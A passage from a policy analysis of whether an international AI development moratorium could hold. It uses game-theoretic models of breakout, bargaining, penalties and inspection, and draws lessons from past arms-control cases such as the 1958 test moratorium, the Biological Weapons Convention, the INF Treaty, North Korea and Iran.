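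The model treats each decision separately, so the date it gives may be too late. Complying in month 18 is worth 2.5 only if the pause then runs to its planned end. If two governments expected it to collapse in month 19, they would value complying in month 18 at little more than the race that followed, and would have less reason to comply. The same reasoning would then apply to month 17 and to every month before it. Gan does not solve this longer game, but suggests that the prospect of repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. A restart scheduled for before the window closes might also prevent the agreement from unravelling.

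In the model, a follower's breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen AI, but that may not be decisive. At the same capability, the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's. Even if the leader waited out the full 36 months, it would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to coerce the leader before the leader recovers.

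If only finishing first counts, the leader's own temptation to cheat matters more. In the baseline, the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, but the leader's computing power grows too. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower's time to respond also shrinks, and the moratorium could hold only until month 12.4.

The baseline payoffs are also milder than those in the scenario used for the rest of the model. In that scenario, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader can't credibly threaten to restart, so no amount of inspection can deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. But by month 10.4, inspection costs more than the states will pay. The moratorium can hold only between those two dates, and something else would have to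 protect it for the first six months.

If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but the moratorium could hold for only about three days because the states would gain so little from pausing. Halving the cost of inspection would let it hold until month 5.3.

### Whether time favours the violator

Gan's timeline is based on growing computing power, and better algorithms could shorten it. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 H100 chips today would need only 1,000, few enough for satellites to miss, after about two years at the slower rate or about seven months at the faster one.

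Progress in AI methods is almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a better method, so a limit on training would have to keep falling to remain effective. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence by sabotage is temporary, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on large clusters that a rival can attack. They still think deterrence could allow time for safety work, and that frontier development may still require clusters big enough to monitor.

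A violator could also prepare before the moratorium begins. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Smuggling has already put many chips outside official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power.

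But a hidden stock of chips does not grow if inspectors track every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to remain workable even as the computation needed for a violation falls. A violator would have only the chips it had hidden at the start, and those would fall further behind the declared ones every year.

The AI Futures Project expects this to make secret projects slow. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, reports in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the group estimates inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The 98.5% estimate looks optimistic for China, since sales records are one of the main ways to find chips and smuggled chips often have none.

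Limits on computing power may also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency improvements help mainly at large scale. Developers who kept scaling up with the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller ones gained far less. Estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 60 a year come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so they may overstate progress under a moratorium, especially for a small secret project.

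*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly models algorithmic progress as depending on the computing power available for experiments, and assumes that research labour is not the bottleneck. If AI systems could make discoveries with few experiments, algorithms might keep improving quickly even when chips were scarce.

Whether a moratorium would hold therefore depends heavily on how early development stops. The research ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would be easier to police while few people can advance frontier AI, because a rival might notice if those people disappeared into a secret programme. Under Plan A, which pauses much later, a violator could use AI systems as expert-level researchers, which no inspector can interview. Copies of such a system would also be hard to control, because a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to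 train, and no state can prove that it has deleted every copy.

The greatest danger in a long pause may come from the declared chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would let AI improve itself about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year without the plan could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could also use every algorithm the parties had published but banned.

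This is compatible with the estimate of more than a decade for a secret project, because that estimate concerns a state using a few hidden chips rather than one that seizes or subverts the declared data centres. Inspectors might notice a seizure at once and still have no time to act. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger and proposes that each country place its data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, since its rival would destroy that government's data centres in return.

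Cheaper inspection could offset a gradual loss of time. The cost of inspection would have to fall by 17% for the baseline moratorium to hold in month 24, which seems achievable if the states keep developing cheaper methods. But the window would keep shrinking after that, so the cost would have to keep falling. Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as the baseline moratorium can hold.

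The most direct remedy is to stop adding chips. In Gan's model, a breakout would then take as long in the fifth year as in the first. Forethought leans towards starting with a halt to hardware growth and slow, controlled improvements in software. Adding chips later would be easier than persuading governments to destroy chips they had already built.

Freezing hardware has drawbacks. Software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and they may produce systems whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. Halting chip production would also raise the cost of keeping the moratorium. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production, and one of those is the draft treaty.

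## Bargaining over the terms

Governments would have to settle many terms before a moratorium could begin, including whether to cap chip production. A state will join only if the agreement leaves it at least as well off as it would be without one (Gan's limit on the burden of inspection that states will accept is an example). The campaign group PauseAI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, argues that China should want an enforceable treaty guaranteeing that other countries will stop too. That may be right, but two states that want a treaty can still disagree about its terms.

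### The bargaining range

Suppose that racing is worth 1.8 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. A moratorium would be worth 1.5 to the leader, which gives up its lead, and 3.5 to the follower. The totals, 2 for a race and 5 for a moratorium, are the same as in the first table, but the leader would now do better by racing, so it refuses to join. If the follower gave it 0.3, in money or in concessions on trade or territory, the leader would be just willing to join. The follower would gain from any transfer below 3.3. Transfers between 0.3 and 3.3 form the bargaining range, the set of deals both states prefer to no deal.

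Some deals in that range would not last. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to either state, inspectors catch half of breakouts in time, and the follower pays the leader at the end if neither state has broken out. The leader then keeps the agreement only if the payment is at least 1.0, and the follower only if it is at most 1.8. Weaker inspection leaves less room for compromise, and if inspectors catch just 32% of breakouts, the only payment that works is about 1.25.

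The bargaining range comes from the bargaining model of war, which starts from a puzzle. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so they could both do better by agreeing in advance to divide it. Suppose one state would win a war with probability *h*, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize. Both states prefer peace if that state's share is between

h(1 − d) and h(1 − d) + d

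If one side has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the prize, both sides would do better with any deal that gives that side between 48% and 68%. The width of this range equals the share that war would destroy. An AI race would cause similar losses through duplicated spending and the risk of catastrophe.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that such a range exists even if nobody can divide the prize. The states could draw lots, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses that fighting would cause. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize. If superintelligence is winner-takes-all, rivals can still imagine deals that both would prefer to a race, but they may not trust each other to honour them.

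### Holding out for better terms

As the repeated games showed, governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time find it easier to enforce an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that they may also find it harder to reach one. In the model, two states first bargain over two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, and neither gets anything until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. If the deal will last for decades, better terms are worth more and another year of waiting matters relatively little, so both states hold out longer.

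Unless one state gives in at once, the average delay is

s / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − s)]

Here *s* is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal than from the other one, *r* is the rate at which states discount the future, and *c₁* and *c₂* are what each state loses every year without a deal. If *s* is 1 and each state loses 5 a year, the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10% and five years at a rate of 2%.

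AI could lengthen or shorten the delay. If the better terms mattered as much as having a deal at all (*c₁* and *c₂* at 1), the delay at a 10% discount rate would be five years. If both governments feared a race enough to put its cost at 20 a year, the delay would be three months.

A large gain from cheating has a clearer effect on enforcement. If *a* is what a cheat gains each year before its rival responds, *z* is its yearly share of the deal and *c* its yearly cost of having no deal, the agreement holds only if the rival responds within

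(1/r) × ln[(a + c) / (a − z)] years

With a discount rate of 10%, *c* at 5 and an equal split (*z* = 0.5), a response within 15 years deters a state that would gain 2 a year by cheating. If the state would gain 50 a year, the response must come within about one year, and the formula assumes that the rival can still punish it by then. Unequal deals are harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has less to lose.

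Uncertainty gives governments another reason to hold out. In a second version of the model, each state knows its own loss from going without a deal but knows only that its rival's is between 1 and 2. At a 10% discount rate, a state with a loss of 1.9 gives in after about six months, while one with a loss of 1.1 holds out for 17 years. For AI, that loss depends largely on how dangerous a government thinks a race would be, so the more frightened government gives in first and gets worse terms. Weisiger (2024) similarly argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that looks eager for nuclear arms control invites its rival to demand concessions elsewhere.

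In a trust game, a government that shows how much it fears superintelligence makes its promise to stop more believable but weakens its bargaining position. Weisiger suggests that pressure from international organisations and campaigners can help, since neither government then has to be the one to ask for talks, though he thinks the effect is limited.

Fearon's result depends on there being only two possible deals. If states can offer compromises, some models predict immediate agreement and others long delays. The model also assumes that nothing else changes while the states bargain. In an AI race, a leading state that expected to reach superintelligence in two years might hold out until there was nothing left to negotiate.

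Governments may not bargain seriously if they doubt that anyone could enforce the result. Fearon expects them to sign vague commitments instead, or to discuss how verification might work. The modest results of this year's summits fit that expectation. They also fit Weisiger's simpler explanation for the lack of interest in nuclear arms control: leaders are not frightened enough of the consequences of failure. During the Cold War, they became frightened enough only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

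### When power shifts too quickly

A state that is about to become much stronger may be unable to placate its rival with concessions, even if it would gladly make them. Powell argues that the rival has to worry that the stronger state can stop making concessions once power has shifted.

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 a year and value each year at 90% of the one before, so that all present and future benefits are worth 10. A war would destroy 20% of this, leaving 8. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today, so its rival can expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 from fighting. Next year, the rising state's chance of winning will jump to 80% and stay there. It will then insist on at least 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, leaving at most 3.6 for its rival. The most it can credibly offer today is all of this year's benefits, worth 1, plus 3.6 from next year onwards, which is worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 today.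 That adds up to 4.24, which is less than 5.6, so the rival does better to fight.

More generally, a peaceful deal is impossible if

δ × M₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

where *M₁* is what the rising state can secure by fighting, *M₂* is what its rival can secure, *B* is the value of everything they have to divide and *δ* is the discount factor. The left side is the shift in power and the right side is what the states save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 3.36 and the saving is 2. A deal would be possible if the chance of winning rose to no more than 61%. It would also be possible if the rise to 80% took four years, because the rising state could hand over all the benefits in each of those years, and its rival would then get 5.8.

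A state on the verge of superintelligence might gain power much faster than that. Its promises to share the benefits would be worth little, and its rival might attack first, as in the earlier example of preventive war. Doubt about what AI can do makes a deal easier to reach. If the rival thought the jump to 80% was only 50% likely and expected no change otherwise, the same kind of offer would be worth about 6.0 to it, and it would accept.

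A rising state could also reassure its rivals by agreeing to limit its own future strength, as some states have done by creating demilitarised zones. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why others do not. A moratorium limits the strength that states can gain from AI, but the problem of shifting power returns if a state breaks out, or when the moratorium ends and both states resume development.

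Some concessions also shift the balance of power. In 1938 Czechoslovakia's territory was valuable to Germany partly because it would help Germany fight for more. Powell finds that a state can safely make such concessions in steps, as long as each step shifts the balance only slightly. In a model where war destroys 20% of the benefits, patient states are sure to fight only if a single concession would raise the recipient's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. A few thousand AI chips would probably be a small step, but an AI model that could automate AI research might not be.

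### Paying a state not to build

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, is more optimistic that concessions can secure a state's restraint. In the theory, a state could build nuclear weapons and a rival wants it not to. If the rival can credibly threaten to attack, or if the weapons cost too much, the state will not build them and the rival need not offer anything. Otherwise, the rival offers concessions and the state accepts them immediately.

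To see why, suppose that a state can demand 0.3 of the benefits each year without a weapon and 0.5 with one. Building the weapon takes a year and costs *k*. If its rival offers a share *z* every year, giving up the weapon costs the state 0.5 − *z* in each later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth 9 × (0.5 − *z*) today, so the state accepts if

z ≥ 0.5 − k/9

If *k* is 0.9, a share of 0.4 is enough, because the state then does as well as it would by building. Its rival keeps 0.6 instead of 0.5. The rival also has a reason to go on paying, because the state would start building if the payments stopped. If *k* is 1.8 or more, the state will settle for the 0.3 it already has.

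The larger the prize, the more a state would demand for giving up the weapon. If the weapon would give its owner everything, as some people expect of superintelligence, the state would demand 90% of the benefits. In an AI race, both states could build it, and they cannot each have 90%. An equal split would satisfy both only if the cost *k* were at least 4.5, or four and a half years' worth of the total benefits. The danger of losing control of superintelligence counts towards that cost, so a bargain may again depend on whether both governments take it seriously.

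The gain from AI is also uncertain, and Spaniel finds that uncertainty can lead a state to offer too little. Suppose the rival thinks there is an 80% chance that *k* is 0.9 and a 20% chance that building costs nothing. Offering 0.5 would always prevent the weapon. Offering 0.4 would fail one time in five, but even then the rival would be left with 0.5, the same as if it had offered 0.5, so it takes the risk. With AI, a failed offer could also bring a risk of catastrophe. If that risk lowered the rival's payoff by more than 0.4 a year, the rival would do better to offer 0.5.

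Agreement is hardest to reach when a state's chance to build will not last. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), Spaniel argues that a state which expects to lose the ability to build has reason to build at once, since its rival will stop compensating it once that ability is gone. *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel, 2015) makes the same argument about a state whose rival cannot threaten war today but will be able to later. A moratorium that gradually dismantled the follower's chip industry would give the follower the same reason to build at once. The follower might accept if both states dismantled their industries together, or if it received most of its compensation before it lost the ability to build.

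### Sharing the benefits

The leader could compensate the follower with benefits from AI, such as access to its existing models, a share of its revenue or medicines its systems helped discover. If this were worth 0.2 to the follower, it would raise the follower's C from 2.5 to 2.7 and lower its threshold detection probability from 32% to 23%. But if the leader lost 0.2 as well, its own threshold would rise to 41%. The best concessions therefore take little from the leader. It might lose only 0.05 by letting another country use an existing model, which would raise its threshold to just 34%.

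However, sharing access to models would also spread AI capabilities faster, leaving the leader less time to respond. Sharing medicines or money would be safer and would also suit countries without frontier developers.

The larger problem is that a moratorium postpones the benefits most worth sharing. The leader can promise the follower a portion of whatever superintelligence eventually produces, but Powell warns about this kind of promise. Sharing would work best as steady payments that either side could stop after a breach. Even these payments would do little to deter a state that expected to get everything by cheating.

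### Leverage over China

The country leading in AI can also make refusing a deal more painful for its rival. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. Throttling would probably mean tighter restrictions on the chips and other technology that China needs for AI.

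Such a threat works by lowering R, the value the follower expects from a race. Suppose a race is worth 1.0 to China and a moratorium that keeps it behind is worth only 0.8. China would refuse to sign, but it would do better to sign if the restrictions reduced the value of racing to 0.6. The threat can also help enforce the agreement. With T at 3.2 and C at 2.5, lowering R to 0.6 reduces the threshold detection probability from 32% to 27%, as long as the restrictions would follow a breach.

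The United States might be tempted to use this leverage to keep its lead instead of offering equal terms. China would then have less to lose by cheating, and its suspicions would seem justified. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a meeting in Beijing at which the American author mentioned the nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The remark came from one unnamed person, but a government that shared the view would look for a trap in any American offer.

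Terms that let China catch up before development restarted would make it more willing to join, but they could also make the moratorium harder to keep unless they came with better inspection. If the two sides were equal, a breakout would put the violator ahead at once.

It is also unclear whether the threat is credible. Restrictions hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Limits on chips alone would cost much less, but Washington has been inconsistent even about those. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, observed in December 2025 that Trump had allowed chip sales to China, apparently without getting anything in return. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (Jenkins, 2026) criticises the administration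 for remaining willing to relax the controls, although it tightened them just before the November summit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with the controls and enforcing them.

The leverage may not last. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China was trying to build its own AI supply chain long before the United States restricted chip sales. The more China succeeds, the less a threat to cut it off will matter, which gives the United States a reason to negotiate early and China a reason to wait. Spaniel's argument about closing windows suggests that a threat to cripple China's AI industry later could also lead China to race now.

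Others doubt that any leverage would be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says the Chinese government is unlikely to make robust AI safety commitments or keep them. If that is right, inspection matters more than what the agreement says, because a state that signs without intending to comply will accept almost any terms.

### Promises of restraint

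The follower may fear what the leader would do with its advantage more than it resents being second. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"). Their aim is to avert a preventive attack on the United States, and they treat a decision not to build superintelligence as a separate option. But China would have the same worry about a moratorium that left the United States ahead, especially about what would happen once the moratorium ended.

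One method is for an American president to promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest see two problems. The damage has to outweigh the gains from dominance, which could be enormous. A reputational loss of 1.0 would outweigh the gain of 0.7 from a breakout when T is 3.2, but not the gain of 7.5 when T is 10. Intentions can also change, because a new government may take over or power itself may make leaders more aggressive. Patell and Guest add that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

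The United States could instead make it difficult or impossible for itself to trample on other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, and more speculative ideas such as escrow. They also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how an AI should behave. But a government could rewrite a specification quickly, and other countries would struggle to check which version a secret military system was using.

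Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible when rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 30% chance that it would then use it to trample China. Together these give China a 9% risk of being trampled. If American promises cut that last chance to 10%, the risk would fall to 3%, which might be low enough for China to accept a deal. The promises would need to last only until China caught up.

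Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would do so for its own benefit, since even a war it won would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that made the standoff more stable over forces better suited to winning. A moratorium would make the promise easier to believe while it lasted, because neither country could build the system the other feared.

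### Expiry dates and exit clauses

An expiry date lowers the stakes of the negotiation. At a discount rate of 10%, an advantage of 1 unit a year is worth 10 units today if it lasts forever, but only 3.9 if it lasts five years. Fearon finds that states therefore agree sooner when the deal will be short. China might accept second place in AI for five years even though it would never accept it permanently.

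This helps less if the first state to restart would win. The ranking at the end of a five-year pause could then become permanent, and the two governments would bargain as hard over the restart as over an open-ended treaty. A known end date also brings back the last-round problem. Fearon thinks this matters little in practice because states seldom know exactly when cooperation will end, but a plan such as Plan A sets the date in advance. A moratorium that the parties had to renew would avoid a fixed end, but they would have to bargain again at each renewal.

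Deadlines for negotiations have a mixed record. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Fearon notes that deadlines trade negotiators set for themselves have mostly failed to draw out final offers, presumably because everyone knew the negotiators could extend them.

An exit clause can make joining worthwhile for a state that doubts whether the moratorium will suit it. Suppose racing is worth 1.0 to a government, which sees a 35% chance that membership will be worth 2.5 and a 65% chance that it will be worth nothing. If the government could never leave, joining would be worth about 0.9, less than racing. If it could return to racing as soon as it was disappointed, joining would be worth about 1.5.

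The right to withdraw reassures hesitant states but makes the agreement less reliable for everyone else. A member can threaten to leave unless the others improve its terms, much as governments threaten trade wars to reopen trade deals. A notice period reduces this danger if inspections continue throughout and the other members have enough time to restart their own programmes. But if the notice period is too long, or if leaving means giving up chips, the right to withdraw no longer reassures a hesitant state.

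### Penalties that keep states out

Heavier penalties deter cheating, but the risk of false alarms also makes them a reason not to join. Suppose that when inspectors report a breach, the accused state stops any breakout and pays a penalty *F*, and the moratorium continues. With a detection probability *p* and a false-alarm rate *f*, cheating does not pay if

F ≥ (1 − p) × (T − C) / (p − f)

An honest state still pays the penalty whenever there is a false alarm, so it joins only if

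F ≤ (C − R) / f

The table shows both limits with C at 2.5, R at 1.0 and a detection probability of 50%.

| Value of a breakout (T) | False-alarm rate | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest state would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 10% | 0.9 | 15 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.4 | 15 |
| 10 | 20% | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10% | 21.9 | 15 |
| 20 | 5% | 19.4 | 30 |

Negotiators can choose from a wide range of workable penalties when the prize is modest. But if the prize is 20 and the false-alarm rate is 10%, no penalty is both heavy enough to deter cheating and light enough for honest states to accept. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% makes an agreement possible again, so more accurate inspection may do more for a moratorium than harsher punishment.

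The penalty can be no larger than the state that gains least from joining will accept. Suppose T is 10, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and one state gains only 0.5 from the moratorium while its rival gains 1.5. The first state would accept a penalty of no more than 5, which is too small to deter its rival. If the rival paid it 0.5, both would gain 1.0 and accept a penalty of up to 10, which is just enough to deter each of them.

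Such a penalty would be hard to collect. An accused state that could leave the moratorium and return to racing would lose only 1.5 by doing so, so it would leave rather than accept a penalty of 9.4. The parties could require a deposit in advance, perhaps money or chips held in a neutral country, but a deposit that large would discourage states from signing.

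## What past treaties and experiments show

Governments have often promised to give up something dangerous, and some have then kept making it in secret. Their record helps us estimate how quickly anyone notices a breach and what the other parties do about it, both of which were assumptions in the models. The closest parallel to an AI moratorium is more than sixty years old.

### A pause without inspectors

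In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no treaty and sent no inspectors. All three had just completed large series of tests, so they gave up little by stopping at first, but they gave up more as their laboratories produced designs they could not test. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

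At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded its first bomb on 1 September. It must have been preparing for months, because it set off dozens more by early November, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. The United States tested a bomb underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. President Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

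The Soviet government had arguably broken no promise, since President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing at the end of 1959. It still gained the head start a cheat would want, because the United States needed time to prepare. A similar delay could rule out an AI moratorium. In Gan's model, the moratorium could not begin if the leader needed eight months to restart, because only four months of its original twelve-month response window would remain.

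The collapse of the testing moratorium did less damage than the collapse of an AI moratorium might, because each side could already do terrible harm to the other and a few months of extra testing did not change that. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty, still in force, that bans all tests except those underground. It was easier to keep than the earlier moratorium because it let them go on developing weapons, and because a test in the atmosphere, unlike an AI training run, is easy to detect.

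### Cheating that stayed hidden

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969, a small sacrifice because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme behind a network of civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Discovery would have embarrassed the Soviet Union, but the convention's only formal remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

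In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Three years later President Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Roberts describes how the American, British and Russian governments responded with a "trilateral process" to bring Russia into full compliance. The process petered out within a few years without opening Russia's military laboratories, and the US government has continued to accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

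Research on AI algorithms would be about as easy to hide as this was, but frontier training would be harder to hide. The case also offers some support for proposals to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, because a single defector revealed more than years of spying had.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was much stricter. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) notes that it banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from each side watching the other. The right to inspect expired in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile around 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the charge, and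 had deployed the missile by 2017.

Russia's motive probably had to do with the disadvantages of keeping the treaty. China and other countries near Russia had never joined and were building missiles of the kind Russia had given up. In *No Losers*, Perkovich suggests that Moscow may have felt the balance had shifted against it, and that a state in this position will want to cheat or leave unless the parties adjust the terms. The same could happen to an AI moratorium if countries outside it caught up with its members.

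The United States left the treaty in August 2019, about eleven years after the first suspected test. This was a weak restorative response, in Iklé's sense, because it also freed Russia to deploy as many of the missiles as it liked. Egel and Vaynman observe that withdrawal is the usual punishment for breaking an arms control treaty and that it destroys the whole agreement. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own promise not to deploy such missiles first.

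The Soviet biological programme went on for well over a decade before the West had good evidence of it, and about six years passed between the first suspected missile test and the American accusation. If inspectors took six years on average to discover an AI breakout, and discoveries came at random, they would have a 15% chance of finding it within 12 months, less than half the 32% that deterrence requires in the baseline example.

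That is probably too pessimistic, because no inspectors had access at the time of the breach in either case. North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992, and within months their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

### Walking out

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. Membership required it to forgo nuclear weapons, a large sacrifice for a poor and isolated government that feared attack. When inspectors asked to see more, North Korea gave three months' notice in March 1993 that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

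The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes William Perry, the defence secretary at the time, who later said officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The two countries instead negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decision.

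The freeze lasted eight years, although the promised reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and, with its partners, stopped sending oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 left the treaty with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006 and now has dozens.

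The bargain therefore delayed a North Korean bomb but did not prevent one, and the exit clause gave other governments very little time. Drafters of an AI treaty could at least specify that if a country suspends its withdrawal notice and later decides to leave, the full notice period starts again. Egel and Vaynman point out that North Korea's departure did not lead other countries to rush for the bomb. An AI moratorium could presumably also survive losing a small member, but not losing the United States or China.

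The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal even though it was one of the deal's enforcers. The deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment and opened its facilities to close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. By American estimates, it lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran was complying in May 2018 when President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions. Perkovich sees a pattern in which Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to leave them.

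Sanctions relief was Iran's main incentive to comply with the deal. A year after losing most of that relief, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by 13 June 2025, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports. That would be enough for about ten bombs if it were enriched further.

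In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants. That September, the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended came back into force under its "snapback" procedure, despite Russian and Chinese objections. This was one of the few real tests of an automatic penalty. The procedure worked as designed, but only after the war and six years of Iranian breaches.

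A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on Iran's nuclear sites (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The strikes hit targets including the enrichment plant at Natanz, according to Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026). In June, American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)).

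Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that the United States and Iran were still negotiating in November. By December, Trump was casting doubt on the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

The strikes did great damage to Iran's programme but left outsiders knowing much less about it. Inspectors have not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran now has or where it is. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year but has not let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In November four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*,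 2026).

An attack on a rival's data centres could have the same effect. Suppose inspectors would catch half of all breakouts, but after an attack the victim expels them and spies catch only a quarter. The chance of detection would then fall below the 32% threshold, making the next breakout more tempting. The victim might also have already copied its most valuable models elsewhere, which is far easier than moving uranium.

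### When states attack

The strikes on Iran add to a longer record. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests found that a state was more likely to do so if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were opposed. They found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back.

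Other researchers have reproduced the result for violent conflict. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that they reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. Rerunning the code also doesn't test whether the original choice of cases and variables was sound.

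The finding about condemnation does not fit every decision. According to Fuhrmann, India planned to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but held back partly because its officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". The United States did not attack Chinese facilities in the 1960s or North Korean ones in 1994, partly because of the likely military consequences. A threat of retaliation may therefore stop some attacks even if it makes little difference on average.

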